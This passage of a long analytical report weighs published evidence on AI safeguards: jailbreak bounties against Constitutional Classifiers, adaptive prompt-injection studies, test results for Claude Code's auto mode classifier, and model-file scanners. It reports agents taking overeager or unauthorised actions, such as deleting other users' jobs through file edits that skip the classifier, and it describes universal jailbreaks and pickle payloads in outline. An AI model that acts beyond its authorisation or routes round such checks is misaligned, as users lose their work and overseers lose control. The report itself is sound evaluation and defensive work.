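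| Average | | 0.7 percent | 8.0 percent | 3.1 percent |

With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the expected damage per year is $7 million with no assistant, $80 million with an assistant without safeguards, and $31 million with an assistant with safeguards. The safeguards cut the uplift, which is the expected damage the assistant adds, from $73 million to $24 million. If the developer's threshold for uplift is $30 million, it may release the model with safeguards.

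The model passes by a thin margin. It would fail if new accounts cost the attacker nothing, because the uplift would rise to about $36 million (interpolating linearly between points on the success curve). It would also fail if the experts expected 13 attempts a year instead of ten. The cost of new accounts comes from a test, but the number of attempts is the experts' judgement, which no red team can check.

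Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values for the inputs. One assumption is that safeguards affect the attacker only by slowing them down. They also think the method would be hard to apply where a few answers are enough to cause great harm, or where the harm follows within days. Still, an estimate such as "ten attempts a year" is specific enough for a hospital or regulator to dispute, unlike the claim that "our safeguards are robust".

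### After release

The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It tests before release and doesn't deploy a model if its estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps testing while the model is in use, and its red team may look for jailbreaks wherever real attackers would, including on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

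Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly any question, suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to finish what they were doing. A one-month response would therefore have been fast enough, though it would be far too slow if an attacker could do the damage in a few days.

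### What a static test set can support

Suppose a vendor's tool stores 420 known attacks in a list and blocks any text that exactly matches an entry. On a static test set made of those 420 attacks, the attack success rate is zero, even though changing one word of any attack would get it through. A very good defence would also score zero, so the score can't distinguish the two. It shows only that the tool blocked these 420 attacks, in this wording, on this date. Extending that claim to other attacks requires evidence about how the tool responds when an attacker rewrites the ones it blocked.

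*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of twelve published defences. The original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attacks on the majority of the twelve.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measure the gap for indirect prompt injection. In their explicit threat model, the attacker can write anything into the material that an AI agent retrieves but can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model. The attacker also knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. A static attacker fixes the text in advance, while an adaptive attacker revises it after observing what the agent does.

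Seven defences were tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, using a small Qwen model. The most successful static attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for the most successful adaptive attack. On a Llama model, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

These two rates aren't comparable because they come from different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on all 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks, which are resource-intensive, ran on only 40. He and colleagues chose those 40 because at least one static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model on each. They acknowledge that this biases the sample towards vulnerable cases.

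Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. If the undefended model was vulnerable in 52 percent of the 420 cases and the defences failed only in those, the static attacks would succeed in 21.7 / 0.52, or about 42 percent, of the vulnerable cases. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases.

Selection is a weaker explanation for the defences that did best in the static test. Some had low static failure rates but failed as much as 50 percent of the time under adaptive attack. A defence that failed in 2 percent of the 420 static cases would have failed in about eight. Even if all eight were among the chosen 40, its static failure rate on that subset would be only 20 percent. Adaptation therefore probably matters a great deal, but the 20-point average doesn't measure how much.

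RETA, the defence developed by He and colleagues, allowed an average of 2.92 percent of adaptive attacks to succeed on one model and 3.75 percent on the other. Six attack methods were each run on 40 cases, so these rates correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs on each model. Here the choice of vulnerable cases makes the result more impressive. But the claim covers only these six methods, 40 cases and two small models, and another attack method could succeed more often.

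### Constitutional Classifiers as a scoped claim

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter what users send to Claude and what it sends back. The claim made for them is one of the more carefully limited in AI safety. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built them against one kind of harm, in which a non-expert uses a chatbot to get through the many steps of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Because a single leaked answer is of limited use to such a person, the researchers defined failure as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions about such weapons.

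Sharma and colleagues invited 405 outside testers to try to jailbreak a prototype and told them how the system was built. They gave the testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers considered 183 testers active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them.

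The advertised "over 3,000 hours" of testing is cautious. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though it relies on testers' own reports and may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour. That might motivate a hobbyist, but we can learn little from it about an attacker with a large budget.

At the half-detail standard, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. The definition of a universal jailbreak has since changed. Cunningham and colleagues, writing about the successor system, describe it as one that works on "a majority" of the questions, and all nine reports would qualify under that wording. At the stricter standard of full detail, no report answered more than five questions, so none would qualify. Sharma and colleagues think that testers often exploited the grading, and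 that high-scoring answers were therefore less useful than they looked.

One report seemed to succeed on all ten, but this was because a programming error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding the report is right for a claim about the classifier, but the report would count in a claim about the product because the user would have received the text.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for any company to sell it. The refusal rate matters to the claim because a filter that refused everything would have resisted the testers even better. The full claim is that 183 informed outsiders, in an estimated 4,720 hours, found no single method that got half-detailed answers to all ten questions from a prototype that refused about 44 percent of normal use.

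The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and was tested in the paper only against automated attacks. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38-point rise therefore come from different systems.

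In February 2025 Anthropic let the public test a chemical-weapons version for a week, using eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Conditions favoured the participants, because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

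### How the claim stands in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to test four successive designs using eight questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers that are at least half-detailed to more than five of the questions. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused |
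|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 percent |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 percent |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 percent |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 percent |

The production version has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but it also had the fewest attempts. At the last generation's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. At the two-stage version's rate, they would find one or none nearly half the time. The improvement is plausible but not established, and the evidence for it is weaker still because attempts by the same tester aren't independent.

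The results for the two-stage version depended on who was attacking it. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both results are correct, but a buyer who heard only the first would have overestimated how well the version resists skilled attackers. Testers in the same kind of programme spent 1,736 hours on the production version, so their results support a claim about that kind of tester.

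In January 2026, Anthropic said publicly that no universal jailbreak had "yet" been discovered in the new system, and that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. These statements are suitably modest. Its claim that refusals fell by 87 percent is less modest, because it compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the old rate of 0.38 percent. Compared with the last-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' table, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

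The result also applies only to Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the first stage of the production system reads that model's internal activations. A new model needs a new first stage and a new test, and Anthropic has since released several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, so a claim has to specify the configuration as well as the model.

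When the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a risky request, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. A user whose harmless question triggers the classifiers gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so the refusal rate no longer measures the full effect of false alarms on users.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. The pause is consistent with the Institute's view that a safeguard adequate for one model needs new evidence for the next, but it doesn't show that the January result was wrong.

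### Disclosure and secrecy

A precise claim can help attackers as well as buyers, because a list of covered harms also shows which harms are not covered. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for security reasons. The Institute accepts that developers may withhold sensitive details from some parties and publish redacted justifications.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, cryptographers publish their designs rather than keep them secret, because outsiders find faults the designers missed and because secrets leak. They keep only the key secret, and its owner can replace it quickly. The threat model in He et al. follows the same rule, with credentials in place of the key.

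The analogy is imperfect because a classifier has no key. Its cutoff and weights are the closest equivalent, but an attacker learns a little about them from every blocked prompt, and replacing them requires retraining and retesting. Publishing the cutoff and weights could save an attacker many hours without giving ordinary buyers anything useful.

Clymer and colleagues' method lets a developer decide case by case whether to count secrecy as protection, by measuring how many hours it adds to an attack. Suppose testers need five hours per answer without knowing the design and three hours if they know it. The extra two hours are real protection, but they disappear when the design leaks. A developer may count them if it says so, though the three-hour figure is the safer claim. Either way, the developer has to state in the report what the testers knew.

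This suggests keeping the terms of the claim public and withholding only what would directly help someone break the tool. A sensible division would be:

| Subject | Public | Shown to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Categories covered and left out | Exact test questions and grading keys |
| Attacker | Assumed skill, budget, access and knowledge | Methods that got past the identity checks |
| Result | Testers, hours, pay, successes and the definition of success | Successful prompts, at least until the developer fixes the flaw |
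| Tool | Version, date, components tested and refusal rate | Cutoffs, weights and training data |
| Response | Promised time to act on a new jailbreak | Signals that trigger a ban |

Developers might be most reluctant to publish the information in the first row, but Anthropic has published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. An attacker could discover most of the gaps by trying a few prompts. A hospital's security team is unlikely to spend time doing that, so without the list it might assume that the classifiers cover everything.

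Withholding the right-hand column is defensible only if an auditor sees it and can publish a verdict that the developer doesn't control. This access creates risks, such as leaks of the withheld details. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has drawn up a matrix of the types of access for outside evaluators of advanced models and the risks of each. For example, an auditor can confirm a cutoff on the developer's premises without taking away a copy of the classifier.

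## Claude Code's auto mode and its several test results

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to let a classifier make most of the decisions that its coding agent, Claude Code, used to leave to the user. Within five months, Anthropic and outside researchers had published results ranging from no successful attacks in 720 attempts to 81 percent of unauthorised actions missed. The tests covered different actions and counted different things, so these results don't contradict one another.

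### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because a programmer can review them through version control, which records changes to the code. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests. The classifier's fast filter flags actions that look dangerous, and a slower reasoning stage then reviews the same material and makes the final decision on those actions.

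The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left those out to prevent the agent's arguments, or hostile text in a file, from influencing the classifier to approve an action. As a result, if the agent proposes an action on job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A separate input probe scans what the agent reads, such as web pages, and adds a warning when something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

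### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic published its first test results for auto mode on 25 March 2026. An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve of, for example by using a password it happened to find.

| Test set | Cases | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False-positive rate | 8.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
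| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6 percent | 17 percent |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95 percent of the fast filter's false alarms. It also cleared about 11 percent of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

A false-positive rate of 0.4 percent is about 40 blocked actions in 10,000. The post doesn't state whether the 10,000 include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If half of them did, the rate among the actions the classifier judged would be 0.8 percent. The post also doesn't mention anyone checking that all 10,000 were harmless, so some of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

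If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 harmless actions is 55 percent. False alarms are tolerable because a blocked agent gets the reason and usually finds another way. Auto mode calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17 percent miss rate matters more to safety, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It corresponds to nine misses in 52. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 percent, so the true rate could be half the published one or nearly double it.

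The fast filter's 6.6 percent doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52 cases, since three would be 5.8 percent and four would be 7.7 percent. The figure may be an average over several runs, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, or it may come from a set of a different size. If the 17 percent is also an average, the interval hardly changes, because running the same 52 cases again doesn't add new ones.

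The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which is a form of verification bias. The actions people noticed were probably more obvious, so 17 percent is more likely to be too low than too high.

The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a narrower interval, roughly 4 to 7 percent, but the cases are invented. They include sending private data to an outside server and hiding passwords in web addresses, often in disguised form. If a generator produced them from a few dozen templates, they amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent cases, and the interval is too narrow.

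The March post lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, hijacking by hostile text, and a goal of the model's own. It gives miss rates only for overeagerness and for data leaks of any cause. The "full pipeline" in the right-hand column of results refers only to the classifier's two stages. The post gives no accuracy figure for the input probe, the other layer of auto mode.

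### Tuning on the test set

Anthropic adjusted the fast filter until it caught more of the overeager test cases than the reasoning stage did. It also used these cases to compare inputs for the classifier, and left out the agent's explanations and tool results because adding them made performance worse. Both decisions are sensible, but because the test cases guided them, results on those cases are no longer an unbiased estimate of performance.

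Suppose a team tries ten versions of a classifier, each with a true miss rate of 20 percent, and the versions make unrelated errors. The best of the ten will miss about six of 52 test cases on average, or 12 percent. If the team publishes that figure, users will still see a miss rate of 20 percent. Versions of one prompt share many errors, so the gap between the published and true rates is usually smaller.

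The adjustment probably biased the 6.6 percent figure in the tool's favor more than the 17 percent figure, because most of the nine misses happened at the reasoning stage. The usual remedy is to tune on one half of the cases and test on the other, but with 26 cases in the test half, the interval would be nearly 30 percentage points wide. The set is small because overeager actions are rare and someone has to catch and label each one. Anthropic planned to keep expanding it.

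A later test came closer to the ideal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

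This is good evidence that the improvement carried over to new attacks. But the published miss rates, 12 percent before and 7 percent after, combine the unseen attacks with the ones Anthropic had worked on. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12 percent, the changes described would have lowered it to nearly 8 percent. The difference is small, though a separate figure for the unseen attacks would have been easy to publish.

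### The stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests that were deliberately close to the edge of what the user had authorised. The requests covered old code branches, cluster jobs, services to restart and stored files to delete. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer cluster, where the user owns one matching job and other jobs have similar names. For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which targets the agent was allowed to touch.

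The agent made 253 changes, 142 of them to unauthorised targets.

| Actions | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3 percent |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100 percent |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0 percent |

The 70.3 percent figure is for the classifier, and the 81.0 percent figure is for the product. Which tier an action went through won't matter to a user whose colleague's job disappears, but it will matter a great deal to a developer trying to fix the problem, because even a better classifier can't catch an edit it never receives.

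The file edits happened partly because the test environment sometimes lacked the normal command for a task. The agent then deleted entries directly from the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. It wasn't trying to evade the check. Projects that keep live operational data in ordinary files could have the same problem, but in a typical software project, editing a source file doesn't delete other people's jobs or stored objects.

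The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Deleting stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, auto mode would have missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64 percent, which is still poor but 17 points below the headline rate.

False alarms were much more common than in March, at 19.8 percent of authorised actions overall and 31.9 percent of those the classifier judged. Many involved commands to restart services that real customers would depend on. The agent often tried again after a block, so a single disagreement could count as several false alarms. Auto mode raised the number of requests completed safely only from 38 to 42 of the 128.

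The classifier missed 94.4 percent of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, compared with 77.6 percent when the request covered a wide group. Ji and colleagues suspect that it treats large deletions as risky instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user. The printed confidence intervals overlap (83.3 to 100 and 65.6 to 88.9), although Ji and colleagues say they do not. They also acknowledge that differences between the tasks explain part of the trend.

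The reference standard was a language model, Claude Opus, which compared each action with the list of authorised targets. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. But those six come from a sample, and at the same rate about 30 of the 253 labels would be in dispute. Labelling errors still can't explain the high miss rate, because it would be 76 percent even if all 30 were among the 115 misses and the actions were really authorised.

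Ji and colleagues say their 81 percent rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent and does not refute it. Their requests put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the classifier doesn't receive the lookup results that might distinguish them. The 52 overeager actions behind Anthropic's figure arose in ordinary work. A buyer should treat 81 percent as the result for one difficult kind of task, on one date, with one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

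### People and the classifier

Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who checked every action carefully. In August, it published a direct comparison.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

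| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The comparison is strong because both reviewers judged the same commands. Even a much more alert group of testers would have been far behind auto mode. If a person and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

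In the table, auto mode missed 4.2 percent of the commands that testers had caught and 12.1 percent of those they had approved, so the commands people overlooked were also harder for the classifier. A test set built from actions that people noticed, such as the 52 overeager actions from March, will therefore tend to make the classifier look better than it is, although nobody knows by how much for those 52.

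The study is a limited comparison with human review. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. A programmer looking after a live customer database would probably read prompts more carefully. But the testers' block rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, and a programmer would also get tired. The study supports the conclusion that auto mode does better than people who click through prompts, but it did not test careful experts.

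It also gives no false-positive rate for either side. The 0.4 percent figure from March suggests that auto mode did not block everything, but it comes from an earlier version and different material.

The testers' interval of roughly 12 to 16 percent is sound because it comes from 1,053 people, each tested once. But the classifier's effective sample size depends on how many different commands and situations it saw, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of different commands. If the vendor used 20, the 89 percent depends mostly on how auto mode handles those 20.

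Anthropic also offers weaker evidence from real use. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate can't establish this, though it may be true, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

A second comparison uses sessions from May and June 2026 that an automated safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. However, these percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each contained serious harm. If the system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones,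 the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that auto mode blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false positives alone would produce the same figure if the classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent and judged about 26 harmless actions per session. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocks to know whether they were useful.

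### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The firm wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as theft of private data or financial fraud. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

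The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If an attack fails once because the agent ignores that kind of text, it will probably fail the other nine times for the same reason. If each scenario counts as one independent case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4 percent for no successes in 72 cases. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would give a limit of about 0.4 percent.

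The truth lies between the two, and statisticians have a standard formula for estimating where:

Effective sample size = number of attempts / (1 + (attempts per scenario − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how alike repeated runs of a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At 0.5, the 720 attempts carry about as much information as 131 independent ones (720 / 5.5), and the upper limit is about 2.3 percent. Because no attempt succeeded, the correlation can't be estimated from the data, so the cautious limit is 4 percent.

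The choice of unit also affects the rate when some attacks succeed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the rate in both units. In its coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without the input probes. The table gives the results for models that reason before they answer.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
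|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 percent | 23 of 40 | 2.09 percent | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 percent | 13 of 40 | 0.18 percent | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 percent | 8 of 40 | 0.41 percent | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 percent | 7 of 40 | 0.09 percent | 5 of 40 |

With the probes on, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in about one attempt in 550 and in one scenario in ten. The rate per attempt applies to an attacker who plants one piece of text and hopes that an agent reads it once, and the rate per scenario to one who can keep trying until something works. When the probes were added for Mythos 5, one rate rose and the other fell, probably by chance.

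These results partly supply the figure that was missing for the input probe in March. They show how much the probes reduce successful attacks, which is what a user needs to know, but they still don't include the share of hostile texts the probes detect or how often they raise a false warning.

A report also has to compare a zero with the result for the same model without the tool. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average with auto mode switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could have prevented two at most. The zero is a good result for the models and auto mode together, but it is almost no evidence about auto mode itself.

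A browser test in the Opus 5 system card is more informative on that point. It used 129 scenarios with ten attempts each in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. Attackers broke the older Opus 4.8 in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. For Mythos 5, the counts were 71 and zero. Auto mode clearly made a large difference here, but the test combined the probes with the classifier, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. The system card describes the two as failing independently, which is a design aim that these results don't measure.

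For the 720 attempts, Trajectory Labs reused attacks it had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, without changing them. For auto mode, they were therefore closer to a static test set than to an adaptive attacker. Later in August, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent in a small targeted test of auto mode.

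*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three successes in five runs for one variant, three in five for another and four in five for the third. The rate for any one variant is very uncertain, because three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent. But one success is enough to show that such an attack exists. If all of Rehberger's runs counted as one more scenario beside the 72, attackers would have broken one scenario in 73, or 1.4 percent, which is well within the 4 percent limit. The 0.4 percent limit per attempt was not a forecast for someone who had studied the product and built an attack for it.

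### How all the figures can be true

A company's miss rate depends on the kinds of danger it faces. The example below applies three of the published rates to two imaginary companies.

| Kind of dangerous action | Miss rate | Share at company A | Share at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11 percent | 70 percent | 20 percent |
| Overeager actions in ordinary work | 17 percent | 25 percent | 30 percent |
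| Clean-up work with ambiguous permission | 81 percent | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| **All dangerous actions** | | **16 percent missed** | **48 percent missed** |

Both companies use the same tool, but company B's rate is three times as high. A company that knows roughly what its agents do can make this estimate for itself, provided it has separate figures for each kind of action. None of these rates covers a targeted attacker, whose share of the danger can change as soon as an attack becomes known.

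Auto mode changed between March and August, though the example treats it as a single tool. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, Anthropic had added rules about where data may go and a check for uncommitted work before commands that could destroy it. A repeat of the April stress test might well give a different result.

Researchers outside Anthropic also use the name for other combinations of software and models. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, includes a system labelled "Claude Code Auto Mode". That system ran Anthropic's official software, but the classifier that makes the decisions was another company's model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the agent was a third company's model. This is a legitimate way to hold conditions equal, and the paper discloses it. But a reader who sees only the results table could wrongly apply the score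 to the product Anthropic sells, which uses a different classifier.

Outsiders can't avoid such compromises entirely. *Ajar* (2026) compares defences that allow or deny an agent's actions. Because Anthropic does not release auto mode as a separate system, *Ajar* had to test it inside Claude Code and persuade the agent to propose each action. The agent never proposed some of them, so auto mode was scored on fewer cases than the other defences. The missing cases aren't a random sample, since they are the ones the model wouldn't produce. In a check, the researchers moved the instruction into the user's message, and auto mode then allowed every action they presented. A tool that looks for the user's consent should behave roughly this way, but it means the position of one instruction can decide the result of a test.

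### What Anthropic disclosed, and the limits it stated

Most of these criticisms are possible only because Anthropic published the details. It reported the results for each stage and the size and origin of each test set, and it disclosed that it had tuned the filter on the overeager cases. It named the software versions in the test and the model that the injection attacks had been optimised against. It also warned against reading the 7 percent from the Apollo pilot as a miss rate for real traffic.

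The March post also analyses the classifier's errors, which many reports don't do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A reader of this analysis could have predicted that the classifier would do badly on the April stress test, which is entirely about the limits of consent.

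Anthropic goes further than its evidence in one place. In its August post, it states that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, including the outside security tests. As published, neither the Apollo pilot nor the Trajectory Labs test had a group of human reviewers. Only the study with 1,053 testers and the comparison of flagged sessions support the claim, and the comparison supports it weakly.

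Anthropic's statements about auto mode's limits are more cautious. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier has too little context about the environment, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In August the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After Rehberger reported his attack, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that it is a convenience feature with a "best-effort" classifier.

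Anthropic's current documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. It also says that, from version 2.1.283, new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default. Many users will therefore rely on the classifier without having read about its limits.

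## Scanners for model files and for language-model weaknesses

Auto mode's classifier checks an agent's actions as they happen, while a scanner usually inspects a model, file or application before anyone uses it. Scanners often find no problems, and the user then has to decide what that result means.

### Two kinds of scanner

Model-file scanners look for code that would run when someone loads a model. The risk comes mostly from pickle, a Python format that stores a model as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that steals passwords. Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3 percent) created on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to June 2026.

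A file scanner reads these instructions without running them. ModelScan, a free tool from the security company Protect AI, flags operations on a list of unsafe ones. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, flags anything that isn't on an approved list. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. Hugging Face runs it alongside ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and scanners from Protect AI and the software company JFrog. All these lists share the weakness that an attack and a harmless model can use the same function.

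Language-model vulnerability scanners send test prompts to a model and judge the replies. In *garak* (2024), a probe sends prompts meant to provoke one kind of failure, such as writing malware, and a detector decides whether each reply is a "hit", meaning the attack worked. By the project's own count, garak now has more than 190 probes. Microsoft's PyRIT uses one language model to write the attacks and another to judge the replies, and it can spread an attack over several turns. Giskard tailors some of its attacks to a description of the application.

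### What "no issues found" can mean

An empty list has at least five possible causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| There is nothing to find | A harmless file gets the label "Safe" |
| The scanner can't read the format | A malicious file in an unsupported format gets the label "Safe" |
| The scanner doesn't test for that problem | A tool identifies a model file but doesn't check it for malicious code |
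| The scanner read the file and missed the problem | ModelScan passed 7 malicious files in one benchmark |
| The scan failed or never finished | A file stays in a queue and gets no label |

In a small experiment reported in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded 11 test files to Hugging Face with its permission. Of the seven malicious files, four were labeled "Unsafe", two were labeled "Safe" and one got no label because it stayed in a scanner's queue, even after a second upload. Of the four harmless files, two were labeled "Safe" and two "Unsafe". The researchers chose the files to test newly discovered flaws, so these counts don't estimate error rates on ordinary uploads.

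The two malicious files labelled "Safe" were in a format called skops, which none of the scanners supported. PickleScan returned "not a pickle", JFrog returned "not a model", and ClamAV and Protect AI returned "No issue". Hugging Face displays the most severe result from its scanners. None of these four results was severe, so it labelled the files "Safe" even though no scanner could check them.

A missing badge is also ambiguous. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the file may be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or its scan may have failed. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified in their sample of repositories, 685 (7.2 percent) had no valid scan result.

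Gaps between categories are easier to overlook, because the tool still reports something about the file. A table in JFrog's documentation for its product Xray gives "generic" models a tick for identification and a cross for detection of malicious content. A customer could see such a model in their company's inventory and assume Xray had checked it.

### Error rates of file scanners

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, and compared it with three others on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Their published miss rates exclude files that a scanner couldn't read. The counts of malicious files below are calculated from those rates but include the unread files.

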